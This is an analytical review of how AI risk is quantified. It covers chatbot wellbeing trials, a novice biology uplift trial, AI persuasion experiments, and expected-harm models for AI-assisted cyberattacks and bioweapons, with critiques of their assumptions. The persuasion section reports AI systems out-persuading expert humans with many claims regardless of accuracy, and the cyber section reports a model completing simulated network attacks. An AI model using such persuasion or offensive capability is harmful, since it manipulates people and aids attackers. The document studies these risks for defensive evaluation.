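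To look for signs of dependence, Kirk and colleagues classified each person by two trends, and 23% liked the chatbot less over time while becoming sadder at parting. They estimate that one extra person shows this pattern for every 23 who get a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. This "number needed to harm" comes from medicine, where the harm might be a stroke. In this trial, the harm is defined by a pair of slopes in questionnaire answers, and a very slight slope counts as much as a steep one. The trial is good evidence about how warmth affects attachment over a month. A risk function would also need to link attachment to harm, and neither health measure showed that link.

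### Assigned use and chosen use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 28-day trial that people often cite as evidence that heavy chatbot use is harmful. Researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three types of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

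In their first analysis, Fang and colleagues compared the groups while holding daily use constant, and found that people with a voice chatbot were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those with text. But the assigned chatbot affected how long people talked. They averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging one, so six minutes a day is heavy use for text but typical for the engaging voice. If lonely people tend to talk longer, comparing two people with equal minutes means comparing a lonelier text user with a typical voice user, and the voice looks beneficial even if it has no effect. In a later revision, Fang and colleagues reported no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

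The remaining finding is that people who chose to use the chatbot more ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after adjustment for their initial scores. This is a correlation. Heavy use may have caused it, but someone whose relationship broke up in the second week could also have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. Adjusting for loneliness on the first day doesn't rule this out. The researchers also have no true starting value for dependence, because they first measured it after a week of use.

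The companion paper by Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, reports that 2,539 people joined the trial and 981 completed it. If people who got on badly with the chatbot were more likely to drop out, they are underrepresented in the results. By comparison, 91% of the people who started talking to Kirk and colleagues' chatbots stayed to the end. The 28-day trial also had no group without a chatbot, so a change shared by all nine groups could have been seasonal.

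To measure the effect of exposure itself, researchers would have to assign daily minutes of use at random, for example 5, 20 or 60. They would need to include long sessions because use is so uneven. Phang and colleagues ran automated classifiers over the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode to detect signs such as affection or a search for emotional support. For most signs, most users showed the sign rarely or never, but a few showed it in more than half their conversations. If harm rises steeply with use, most of it could fall on people like these few, and researchers would learn little about them from a trial in which the average person talks for five minutes a day.

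### Novices in a laboratory

For deliberate misuse, the response to measure is uplift, which is how much access to an AI system increases a person's chance of success. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured uplift in a real laboratory. The study gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks that resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless stand-ins. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters.

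Four of 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With so few successes, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

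The researchers then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the intermediate steps, even where they didn't finish the task. These results make a modest benefit more likely than none, but they don't establish one, because the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect.

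Multiplying the per-task uplift to estimate the uplift for a series of tasks can mislead. For three such tasks in a row, the result is 1.42³, or about 2.9, and cubing the ends of the interval gives a range from 0.4 to 18. This calculation assumes that AI helps people who passed the first task as much with the second as it would help everyone. In the trial's own model, which allows for differences in skill between participants, the uplift for the core sequence is only 1.32.

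Hong and colleagues also checked whether people who used AI more did better at growing cells, the task with the most successes. They found no significant relationship and argue that this counts against a simple dose-response curve. The evidence for that is weak, because the interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.71 to 2.73 and participants chose how much to use the models. Those who struggled may have asked more questions, which would hide a real benefit.

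The trial therefore estimates one quantity in a risk function, how far a novice's chance of success changes with access to AI models from the summer of 2025. It doesn't measure how many people would try, whether they could obtain materials and a laboratory, or what an expert could do with the same help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

Reporting uplift as a ratio can mislead when success is rare. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose dividing people's performance with AI by their performance without it. If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, which they would treat as a warning that AI has made a new kind of harm possible. In a small trial, an infinite ratio may only be luck, because even if none of ten unaided people succeeds, their true success rate could be as high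 as 31%. A ratio also hides the absolute change, since a rise from 1% to 2% and one from 40% to 80% are both twofold.

### Persuasion

Persuasion experiments can be much larger, because a conversation takes minutes and researchers can measure its effect immediately. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

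| Persuader | Average shift compared with control |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI limited to human length and speed | about 9.7 points |
| AI | 13.9 points |

The row for the limited AI is the most informative for a risk function. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages as short and slow as the debaters', it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, which means that each doubling of the number of claims adds about the same amount. Going from 12 claims to 37 added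 4.2 points, or roughly 2.6 points per doubling.

The relationship between the number of claims and persuasion looks like a dose-response curve with a measurable dose, but only part of the evidence for it comes from random assignment. The limit on the AI changed the speed and length of its messages as well as the number of claims, and people also felt less understood and enjoyed the conversation less. An experiment that varied the number of claims at a fixed length and speed would separate the effect of the claims from the effects of length and speed. Accuracy seems to matter little, since accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Making a model more truthful therefore wouldn't necessarily make it less persuasive.

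In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity. The experiment measured real behaviour, but people may be harder to persuade when more than £1 is at stake.

When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to 2,782 participants a median of ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Two measurements can't determine the shape of the decline. The AI's effect could have shrunk at a steady percentage rate, halving every 3.6 months, or it could equally have dropped within a week to a small permanent change. A campaign that talks to voters a month before an election would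 keep most of its effect in the first case and little in the second.

The average shift also can't simply be multiplied by the number of voters. Participants were paid to hold a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and most people would ignore a stranger who wanted to discuss housing policy for that long. Rival campaigns could also use AI on the same voters, and the effects might then cancel, or people might stop listening to anyone. An experiment in which each person talks to only one persuader can't show which would happen.

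### Harms too rare for a trial

The worst outcomes that people attribute to chatbots, such as psychosis and suicide, are too rare for trials of this size to detect. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button to report harm, and people pressed it only for technical problems. Even if none of the 1,996 people who talked to the chatbot came to serious harm, the true rate could be as high as 0.15% a month. Among ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in late 2025, that rate would mean 1.2 million people seriously harmed each month.

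Averages don't reveal rare, severe harms either. Suppose a chatbot has no effect on most users but lowers the emotional health of one in a thousand by three standard deviations, a catastrophe for that person. The average would fall by only 0.003 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues' interval for emotional health extends 0.05 either side of zero, so their study could not have detected that change. If a chatbot doubled the rate of an outcome that normally affects one person in 10,000 during a trial, researchers would need about 235,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

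Trials of misuse are also limited because researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to carry out an attack. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest testing people on harmless tasks and checking whether their performance predicts how well they do on similar tasks. In their example of a passing mark, the harmless task explains more than 25% of the variation, which could leave nearly three-quarters unexplained. The check can only use tasks that are safe to run, so applying the results to the dangerous task is always an extrapolation.

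New models also arrive faster than researchers can finish trials. Vaccaro and colleagues propose estimating a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, with a formula fitted to earlier trials:

uplift = β₁ × (first score) + β₂ × (second score) + …

Each β is a constant that the trials would determine. The formula would make an estimate easy to update, but it assumes that uplift rises linearly with each score. To test that assumption, researchers would need comparable trials of several generations of models. Hong and colleagues' study can't provide this comparison because its participants used many models at once, some of which came out during the study.

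A large developer has enough users to detect rarer harms, and it could give a new version to a random half of them first. Phang and colleagues think that users should know about any experiment on their emotional well-being and agree to take part. That is reasonable, but people in a crisis may be less likely to agree, and their response is the most important to measure.

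## Expected-harm models for cyber and biological misuse

A trial can show how much an AI model helps people with a particular task. To estimate a year's damage from misuse, an analyst also needs to know how many people would try, how often, and how much damage each success would do. Researchers have now estimated all of these factors for cyberattacks and multiplied them together. They relied on judgement for most of the numbers because nobody has measured them.

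### From a scenario to a total

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, which studies how to manage AI risk, set out a six-step method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They begin by choosing scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Their lists for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, so they keep a few that are plausible, mostly familiar from past incidents, and likely to change with AI.

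Next they break each scenario into four factors:

annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each step of the attack. Small steps are easier to estimate than large ones, but splitting a step can leave out ways to complete it. A model that splits "getting into the network" into named routes omits any route nobody listed, whereas an expert who judges the step as a whole allows for every way in.

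The third step is to estimate the baseline, which is the harm without AI. The modellers use incident reports, statistics and case studies, and a specialist reviews the result. In one check, they falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the supporting arguments, before giving all twelve to a reviewer. He objected to all three. This suggests that he can spot false estimates, but it doesn't show that the other nine were right.

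In the fourth step, they choose an indicator for each factor, which at present means a benchmark. The benchmark should have tasks that resemble the factor, be accepted by other researchers, and be hard enough that current models still fail much of it. They then rank its tasks by difficulty and pick about five that span the range.

### How a score becomes a probability

In the fifth step, the modellers connect the benchmark to the attack. No one has counted how often criminals succeed with a model that can solve a given hacking task, so the modellers ask experts to estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to a model would be to complete a given step of the attack if that task were the hardest one the model could solve. A model counts as solving a task if it succeeds more than nine times out of ten.

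Suppose an expert thinks that a group without AI has a 30% chance of getting into a company's network. She then estimates the group's chance with help from models that can solve benchmark tasks up to the first, second, third, fourth and fifth, and answers 32%, 35%, 45%, 50% and 60%. Modellers can interpolate between these five points to draw a curve. When a developer releases a new model, its benchmark score determines where on the curve it falls. The curve's height and shape come from the expert, and the score provides no evidence about either.

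Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. The experts then discuss their reasons and answer again separately.

The last step combines the answers. A best guess is the value that someone thinks most likely, which can be well below the average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, Murray and colleagues fit a distribution whose mean is

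(a + 4m + b) / 6

where a and b are its lowest and highest values and m is the best guess. If an expert's best guess is 100 attackers and her distribution runs from 50 to 600, the mean is 175. Multiplying best guesses would therefore understate the expected harm whenever experts can imagine much larger values but not much smaller ones.

A computer then picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. Each draw uses only one expert because an expert who expects more attacks may also expect more of them to succeed. Mixing experts would lose that link, as averaging did for the factory's injuries.

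The resulting distribution describes the experts' uncertainty about average harm, not how much harm varies from year to year. Murray and colleagues say the method probably underestimates risks dominated by rare, enormous losses, and they recommend modelling those separately.

### Nine scenarios and nine experts

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. They used two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench consists of hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench is based on the rewards companies pay for finding security flaws.

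The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine covered one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. The scenario has ten factors, so with five tasks per benchmark, each expert had to make about 50 estimates per round. For the other scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented security specialists, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

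In seven of the nine scenarios, the models available in October 2025 increased the estimated harm above the baseline. The estimates rose further for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task on both benchmarks. AI didn't consistently help skilled attackers more than unskilled ones, or the reverse. Each of the four factors contributed to the increase in some scenarios. Among 14 types of attack step, AI helped most with getting in, running malicious code and doing the final damage.

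For the ransomware scenario, the researchers could compare the simulated experts with human ones. Their probabilities differed by less than 6% on average and never by more than 15%. But for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. These differences compound because the formula multiplies its factors. If all three quantities in it were 70% lower, the total would be about 1/37 as large. The human experts did predict much larger increases in total risk than the simulated ones, in some cases more than ten times larger.

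The gap suggests that the estimates for the other eight scenarios may be too low, but the human experts' estimates may also have been too high. Estimates of probabilities stay fairly close together because they can't exceed 1, but estimates of how many new criminals AI will attract have no upper limit. The human experts disagreed more about quantities as the tasks became harder, so the models' estimates are least certain for the most capable AI.

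Some answers also raise doubts about the curves. One human expert set a factor at a third of its baseline value, apparently without considering the baseline. Another gave the same value for all five tasks. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less harm from an AI that could solve a harder task, although they had been told in the prompt that it could also solve all the easier ones. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, which they publish so that other experts can dispute specific ones.

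The indicators also become outdated quickly. In July 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) put the best Cybench score at about 93%. A risk curve that ends at the hardest Cybench task gives the same estimate for every model that can do more than that task requires. The paper therefore bases its own risk model on The Last Ones, the simulated company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute.

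### A baseline of $500 billion

Anterola and colleagues wanted to compare the safety thresholds of different AI companies in a common unit, and they chose expected annual harm. They count attempts directly instead of multiplying attackers by attempts per attacker, so each type of attack, or pathway, has three factors:

expected harm = attempts × probability of success × harm per success

They add up the pathways and multiply by a number that depends on how the developer releases the model.

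Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) put baseline losses from all cybercrime at $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They scaled up surveys of British businesses and American individuals and used figures on security spending. The FBI received reports of only $16.6 billion in losses in 2024, but many victims never report a crime, and the FBI's total doesn't cover the whole world.

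Anterola and colleagues divided the $500 billion among ten pathways. For phishing, in which criminals trick people into revealing passwords, they assumed 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and $10,000 of harm per success, which gives $80 billion. They chose the values for all ten pathways so that the results would add up to the baseline, so the total cannot be used to check the individual values. The baseline also includes money spent on defence, which the model counts as damage from successful attacks.

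To estimate what AI adds, they assumed that a publicly available model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would lead to 20% more phishing attempts, and that 12% of these would succeed:

0.20 × 80 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

The same calculation for all ten pathways gives $67.9 billion a year:

| Attacks | Baseline harm | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and common malware | $120 billion | $26.40 billion |
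| Email fraud and ransomware against smaller firms | $140 billion | $23.25 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $150 billion | $18.00 billion |
| Attacks on hardened, critical or national targets | $90 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.90 billion |

The first two rows, which cover the less skilled attackers, account for $49.65 billion, or 73% of the total.

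Only the third row depends on The Last Ones. Anterola and colleagues used Mythos Preview's later result, 6 complete attacks in 10 attempts, as the success rate for AI-assisted attacks on large companies. The model's whole relationship between measured capability and harm is therefore a straight line:

added harm in billions of dollars = 49.9 + 30 × success rate on The Last Ones

A success rate of 60% gives $67.9 billion. GPT-5.5's original result of 20% gives $55.9 billion, and a model that never completed the attack would still add $49.9 billion, which is most of either estimate. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this. Their proposed trigger for extra safeguards is any complete attack on the range, and they don't rely on the dollar figures to justify it.

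### What other assumptions would give

The calculation assumes the form of the risk function in several places. Each row of the table below changes one assumption and keeps the other published inputs.

| Changed assumption | Harm added by AI |
|---|---|
| None | $68 billion |
| Harm grows with the square root of the number of attempts | $33 billion |
| AI-assisted attacks on large companies succeed 8.4% of the time | $52 billion |
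| Each added success does 20% more harm | $81 billion |
| Existing attackers also reach the higher success rates | $164 billion |

The published model is linear in attempts, so 20% more phishing means 20% more harm, before counting any improvement in the success rate. But criminals compete for victims, and money that one criminal has stolen is no longer there for another to steal. The square-root row shows the effect of moderate crowding. Automation could have the opposite effect. If agents can run attacks without people, the number of attempts may depend on the model's capability and the attacker's budget instead of the number of criminals. Anterola and colleagues consider their estimate conservative in this respect.

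The paper also estimates the success rate for large companies by multiplying the probabilities of the separate steps, which it takes from the ransomware scenario in the SaferAI study. This gives 8.4%, about a seventh of the 60% from the cyber range. The paper presents both figures as estimates of the same quantity and doesn't resolve the conflict. The 60% may well be too high for real companies because the range has no active defenders. The 8.4% isn't reliable either, since the borrowed probabilities describe a different attack.

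The published model holds harm per successful attack fixed. AI might raise that harm by helping criminals reach richer companies, which the SaferAI study treats as a possible effect. AI might also lower the harm per successful attack if the extra attacks target smaller victims that weren't previously worth the effort.

The last row makes the biggest difference. The $67.9 billion counts only attempts that wouldn't have happened without AI. It assumes that the criminals behind the original 80 million phishing attempts keep their 10% success rate, although they could use the same AI model as the newcomers. If their rate also rose to 12%, phishing would cause another $16 billion of harm. Applying the same correction to every pathway where AI raises the success rate adds $96.5 billion.

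A further assumption is that the pathways are separate. A criminal may steal a password by phishing and sell it to a gang that uses it for ransomware. More phishing would then also mean more ransomware, which the sum would miss. But if the baseline for each crime already includes the damage from the stolen password, adding the two counts that damage twice. To avoid both errors, an analyst would have to trace how attacks lead to one another, as in an event tree, and count the harm only at the end of each path.

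All the dollar figures also scale with the $500 billion baseline. The harm added by AI is $13.6 billion at the low end of the baseline's interval and $135.8 billion at the high end. Unlike the SaferAI researchers, Anterola and colleagues use single values throughout, so their total has no probability distribution combining this uncertainty with the others.

### Multipliers for access

To compare release conditions, Anterola and colleagues set the multiplier for a public interface at 1 and chose the others relative to it:

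| Release condition | Multiplier | Harm added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public interface | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public interface with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use | About 0 | Less than $0.01 billion |

The ranges reflect differences between attackers. Identity checks would stop most petty criminals, but a government's hackers could pose as a legitimate company. In principle, each multiplier is the product of how many attackers get access, how much of the model's capability they can use, how fast they can work and how often they escape detection, plus a term for leaks. Anterola and colleagues had no measurements of these quantities and describe the multipliers as their own priors.

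The formula also assumes that harm is proportional to the multiplier. Suppose identity checks exclude 99% of would-be attackers, but one who gets through sells access to the rest. Attackers then hold 99% fewer accounts, but the harm may hardly change. If instead a few skilled gangs do most of the damage, excluding them could cut harm by a much larger percentage than it cuts the number of users.

They use $1 billion a year as a reference point. Exposure under public access would have to fall to about 1.5% of its current level to bring the central estimate down to that amount. The estimate for vetted access is below it, at $0.32 billion, but would exceed it if the multipliers for vetted access were a little over three times as large. Nobody has measured those multipliers, so the model can't establish that vetting is sufficient.

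The $1 billion figure comes from California's SB 53, an AI safety law that applies it to a single incident. The model's total consists mostly of small crimes, including nearly two million successful phishing attacks at $10,000 each. A developer's total could therefore be many times $1 billion without any risk of the kind of incident the law describes.

### Subtracting the defenders' gains

Security teams also use AI, but the $67.9 billion ignores any benefit from that. Anterola and colleagues tested the omission by reducing the part of the added harm that comes from less skilled attackers, where they think defensive AI is most mature:

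| Reduction in that part | Total added harm |
|---|---|
| None | $67.9 billion |
| 25% | $55.5 billion |
| 50% | $43.1 billion |
| 75% | $30.7 billion |
| 100% | $18.25 billion |

They conclude that the harm from public access would remain well above $1 billion even if defenders cancelled all the added harm in the two lowest groups. This holds for every row, but the test only lets defensive AI prevent crimes that offensive AI caused, whereas a better spam filter also blocks phishing emails that people wrote themselves. If defensive AI reduced the original $500 billion by about 14%, it would offset all the harm that attackers' AI adds. The model supports the claim that public access to such an AI could cause more than $1 billion of gross harm, but it doesn't show that the world would be worse off overall.

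### Why there is no number for biology

Anterola and colleagues use the same three factors for biological weapons, but measure harm in casualties instead of dollars. They decline to estimate the number of attempts or the casualties per success, so they give no total for expected casualties.

For cybercrime, they could start with a large known harm and ask how much AI would add. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the baseline is effectively zero. No one has observed how often a complete attempt succeeds, and the casualties are hypothetical. Experts can still estimate probabilities, but there are no incidents to check them against. The SaferAI researchers point out that the lack of attacks sets an upper limit on their rate. By the calculation used earlier for power plants, 20 years without an attack would rule out rates above about one every seven years. That limit is far too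 loose to be useful for an event that could kill millions.

The model divides an attempt into stages, all of which must succeed. AI mainly helps with the stages that require information, while others require materials, physical work and practical skill. A difficult physical stage therefore keeps the overall probability low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has a 50% chance of completing the informational stages and a 0.1% chance of completing the physical ones. Its overall chance is 0.05%, and perfect information would raise it only to 0.1%.

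That is still a doubling. A physical bottleneck keeps the absolute probability small, but it doesn't limit the percentage by which better information can raise that probability. If a successful attack would cause catastrophic casualties, doubling even a tiny probability can add a lot of expected harm.

A model understates the risk if it includes only one route through a stage that has several. For example, a group that can try three independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, has a 27% chance of completing the stage. Anterola and colleagues also expect automation to make some of the physical work easier, so they regard the bottlenecks as temporary protection.

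They looked for a biology test comparable to The Last Ones, which tests hacking, and found none. Existing tests mostly cover knowledge, and models have already reached the top scores on some of them. Anthropic's own trials come closer to testing the complete process. People scored 1.82 times as high on written protocols with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, but Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so the differences may be due to chance. The eight-week laboratory trial of novices measured physical work, but covered only part of the process.

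According to the SaferAI researchers, there is no set of expert estimates for each stage, with intervals, from a panel that includes weapons and biodefence specialists. They cite work by Righetti that gives numbers for biological risk, but under hypothetical conditions, such as a stated increase in the share of science students who could complete a laboratory task. Such estimates help show what a trial result would imply. Declining to give an unconditional total seems right. Choosing values for all three factors would have produced one as easily as it did for cybercrime, but there would have been no equivalent of the $500 billion to base it on.

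### Networks instead of chains

Multiplying the success probabilities of an attack's steps gives the correct overall probability only if each one is measured among attackers who completed the earlier steps. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and complete any step with probability 0.8, while the other half complete any step with probability 0.2. The average for each step is 0.5, so multiplying the averages for a five-step attack gives a success rate of 3%. The true rate is 16%, because nearly everyone who reaches the later steps is skilled.

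The experts in the SaferAI study had to judge each step assuming the previous one had succeeded. This corrects the problem if they remember that those who get that far are unusually skilled. A Bayesian network can represent the cause of the problem directly. It is a diagram with arrows from each factor to the factors it influences, and a table of probabilities for every factor. In the example, an arrow would run from skill to each of the five steps.

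The SaferAI models are also Bayesian networks, but they are mostly chains of attack steps that start from a benchmark score. They leave out some important links. For instance, the number of attackers doesn't depend on the success rate, although a higher rate would probably attract more of them.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with a network Jackson proposed earlier. Her network represents the wider system instead of the steps of one attack, and includes defences as separate factors. It is meant to estimate the probability that a threat crosses a limit set by regulators, which could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment.

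This design makes it easier to ask what a better defence would achieve, but it needs more numbers. If a factor has ten influences, each either present or absent, its table needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations. The arrows also can't form a loop, so an ordinary network can show that attacks lead to better defences, but not that those defences then change the attacks.

Yu and colleagues' estimate of a platform's annual liability avoids these difficulties by leaving out attackers and attack steps. It needs far fewer numbers, but it cannot represent a defence or an attacker who changes tactics.

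### Checking models without outcomes

Jackson and colleagues also report on a workshop where 22 experts discussed obstacles to better AI risk models. Several of the modellers are co-authors, including Malcolm Murray, lead author of both SaferAI papers, so the criticisms come partly from people who build such models.

The main obstacle is the lack of outcomes to compare with the predictions. Insurers can check a flood model against past floods, but the catastrophes in AI risk models haven't happened, and the models exist partly to prevent them. Even for ordinary cybercrime, estimates of damage vary widely, and incident records rarely show whether the attacker used AI. As criminals adopt AI for routine work, it also becomes harder to find out how they would have done without it.

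Small changes in uncertain inputs can also change a model's conclusions. Analysts can vary the inputs to find out which ones matter, and check whether the same ones still matter when different experts supply the numbers. These tests can reveal a fragile model, but they don't test the formula that combines the inputs, so a model can pass them and still be wrong.

Adding more factors to a model doesn't necessarily help. Five factors have 10 pairs that might depend on each other, and ten factors have 45. Most models assume that the factors are independent. Jackson and colleagues say this is rarely justified, because an AI that is good at one step of an attack tends to be good at the others. But estimating all the dependencies could add more uncertainty than it removes.

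The participants also thought that many current risk models may give only a lower bound on risk, since they cover a few of a vast number of scenarios. That makes them better suited to choosing between defences than to showing that an AI model is safe. Even a lower bound requires sound estimates for the scenarios covered, and the table of alternative assumptions suggests that these estimates can be too high or too low.

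Many participants favoured building several models and comparing them, as climate scientists do. Jackson and colleagues suggest that agreement on which defence works best may matter more than agreement on total damage. This is sensible as long as the models differ in form. If two models multiply the same factors, both will show that halving the number of attempts is worth as much as halving the success rate, whatever numbers they contain. Using AI systems as simulated experts creates a similar problem, since they may share biases and would be estimating the dangers of systems much like themselves.

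Murray and colleagues propose registering predictions before researchers run new uplift trials. Security companies could also check one of their models, which implies that once AI can solve everything on BountyBench, each ransomware gang will carry out substantially more attacks in which it both encrypts a victim's files and threatens to publish them. The increase should be large enough to appear in data on real attacks, so its absence would probably mean the model is wrong. The cause of an increase would be harder to establish, because AI models, criminals' methods and companies' defences will all have changed in the meantime.

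## When hazard, exposure and defence change one another

Criminals look for new methods when companies improve their defences, and companies improve their defences when attacks succeed. A function fitted to last year's attacks therefore reflects how criminals and companies reacted to each other that year. If an analyst uses it to predict the effect of changing one factor, the prediction can fail even if every measurement was accurate, because the other factors may change in response.

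A defence can change exposure even without an intelligent opponent. Suppose a levee cuts the annual chance of a flood from 2% to 0.5%, and a flood would do $30 million of damage to the houses behind it. The expected loss should fall from $600,000 a year to $150,000. But the levee also makes the land more attractive to builders. If the number of houses quadruples, the expected loss returns to $600,000, and each flood now does $120 million of damage. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) lists this effect among the deeper uncertainties in flood models. Engineers can at least count the new houses and run the model again, because a river doesn't react to their calculations, whereas terrorists may well change their plans in response to a risk analysis.

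### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

American officials have often estimated the risk of terrorism with the formula

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds, and consequence is the damage if it does.

The National Research Council thought the three factors were a good way to organise an analysis, but concluded that their product was "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism. The factors usually depend on one another. Conditional probabilities can account for that, but feedback is harder to represent in the product, because a decision that changes one factor also changes the others. Norman Rasmussen, who directed the reactor safety study, gave a similar warning in 1976. His study assumed that failures were basically random, which he said would not hold for deliberate human action.

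The same review judged the department's models of earthquakes, floods and hurricanes to be near the state of the art. The department's formulas for security grants were much cruder. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) set vulnerability to 1 for every applicant, partly because it didn't have the staff to assess them all. A city that halved its vulnerability would therefore have kept the same score. For most programmes, FEMA weighted threat at 20% and consequence at 80%. Population dominated the consequence score, so the formula came close to ranking places by population.

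Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, also argues that risks calculated this way for separate targets can't simply be added up, and that the scores don't show where to spend money on defence. He recommends predicting the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then choosing the defence that leaves the smallest loss.

### Moving the attack

In an invented example, a terrorist group will attack either a port or a railway station this year. An attack on either has a 50% chance of success, and a successful one would cause $100 million of damage at the port or $80 million at the station. The group sees the defences and chooses the target with the larger expected damage. The government can afford to reduce the chance of success by a total of 25 percentage points across the two targets.

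| Defence | Expected damage at port | Expected damage at station | Target | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | $40 million | Port | $50 million |
| All at the port | $25 million | $40 million | Station | $40 million |
| Two-thirds at the port, one-third at the station | $33.3 million | $33.3 million | Either | $33.3 million |

Before the government spends anything, the threat is 1 for the port and 0 for the station. The product therefore gives a predicted saving of $25 million from defending only the port. The actual saving is $10 million, because the group moves to the station. All of that saving comes from the first 10 of the 25 percentage points at the port. Splitting the money between the two sites saves $16.7 million, although the original calculation put the station's risk at zero.

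Brown and Cox (2011) show in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that keeping the risk assessment secret wouldn't necessarily help. In their example, attack A has a 30% chance of success, attack B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths from one attack to 100,000, or from each to 200,000. B looks like the attacker's obvious choice, so a defender using a conventional analysis would defend only against B and predict 60,000 expected deaths. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, and tries A if it wouldn't. Defending only against B then leaves 180,000 expected deaths, while defending against both leaves 144,000.

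Even accurate records of past attacks can point the wrong way. In another of their invented examples, 46% of type A attacks succeeded and only 11% of type B, so type A looks like the weakness. The defender doesn't know that most type A attacks came from elite teams and most type B attacks from ordinary ones:

| | Type A successes | Type B successes |
|---|---|---|
| Elite teams | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
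| Ordinary teams | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both kinds of team succeed more often with type B. If stronger defences against type A made every team switch to type B, the overall success rate would fall from 29% to 11%, judging by the totals. But if each kind of team kept its own success rate with type B, the overall rate would rise to 49%.

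There is evidence that terrorists switch between kinds of attack. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, studied quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988. They found strong evidence that some kinds of attack are substitutes, so that suppressing one increases another, and that others are complements, which rise and fall together. A later review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley combined five studies of the metal detectors and passenger screening that airports introduced in the early 1970s. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, these measures reduced hijackings by about 6 per unit of time, while other attacks, such as bombings and assassinations, rose by about 6.8. The effect on all attacks together was not statistically significant.

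An evaluation that counted only hijackings would have overstated the detectors' benefit. The detectors could still have been useful, because the incident counts weight a hijacking and a small bombing equally. The studies also mostly cover the same two decades, when terrorism could have changed for other reasons.

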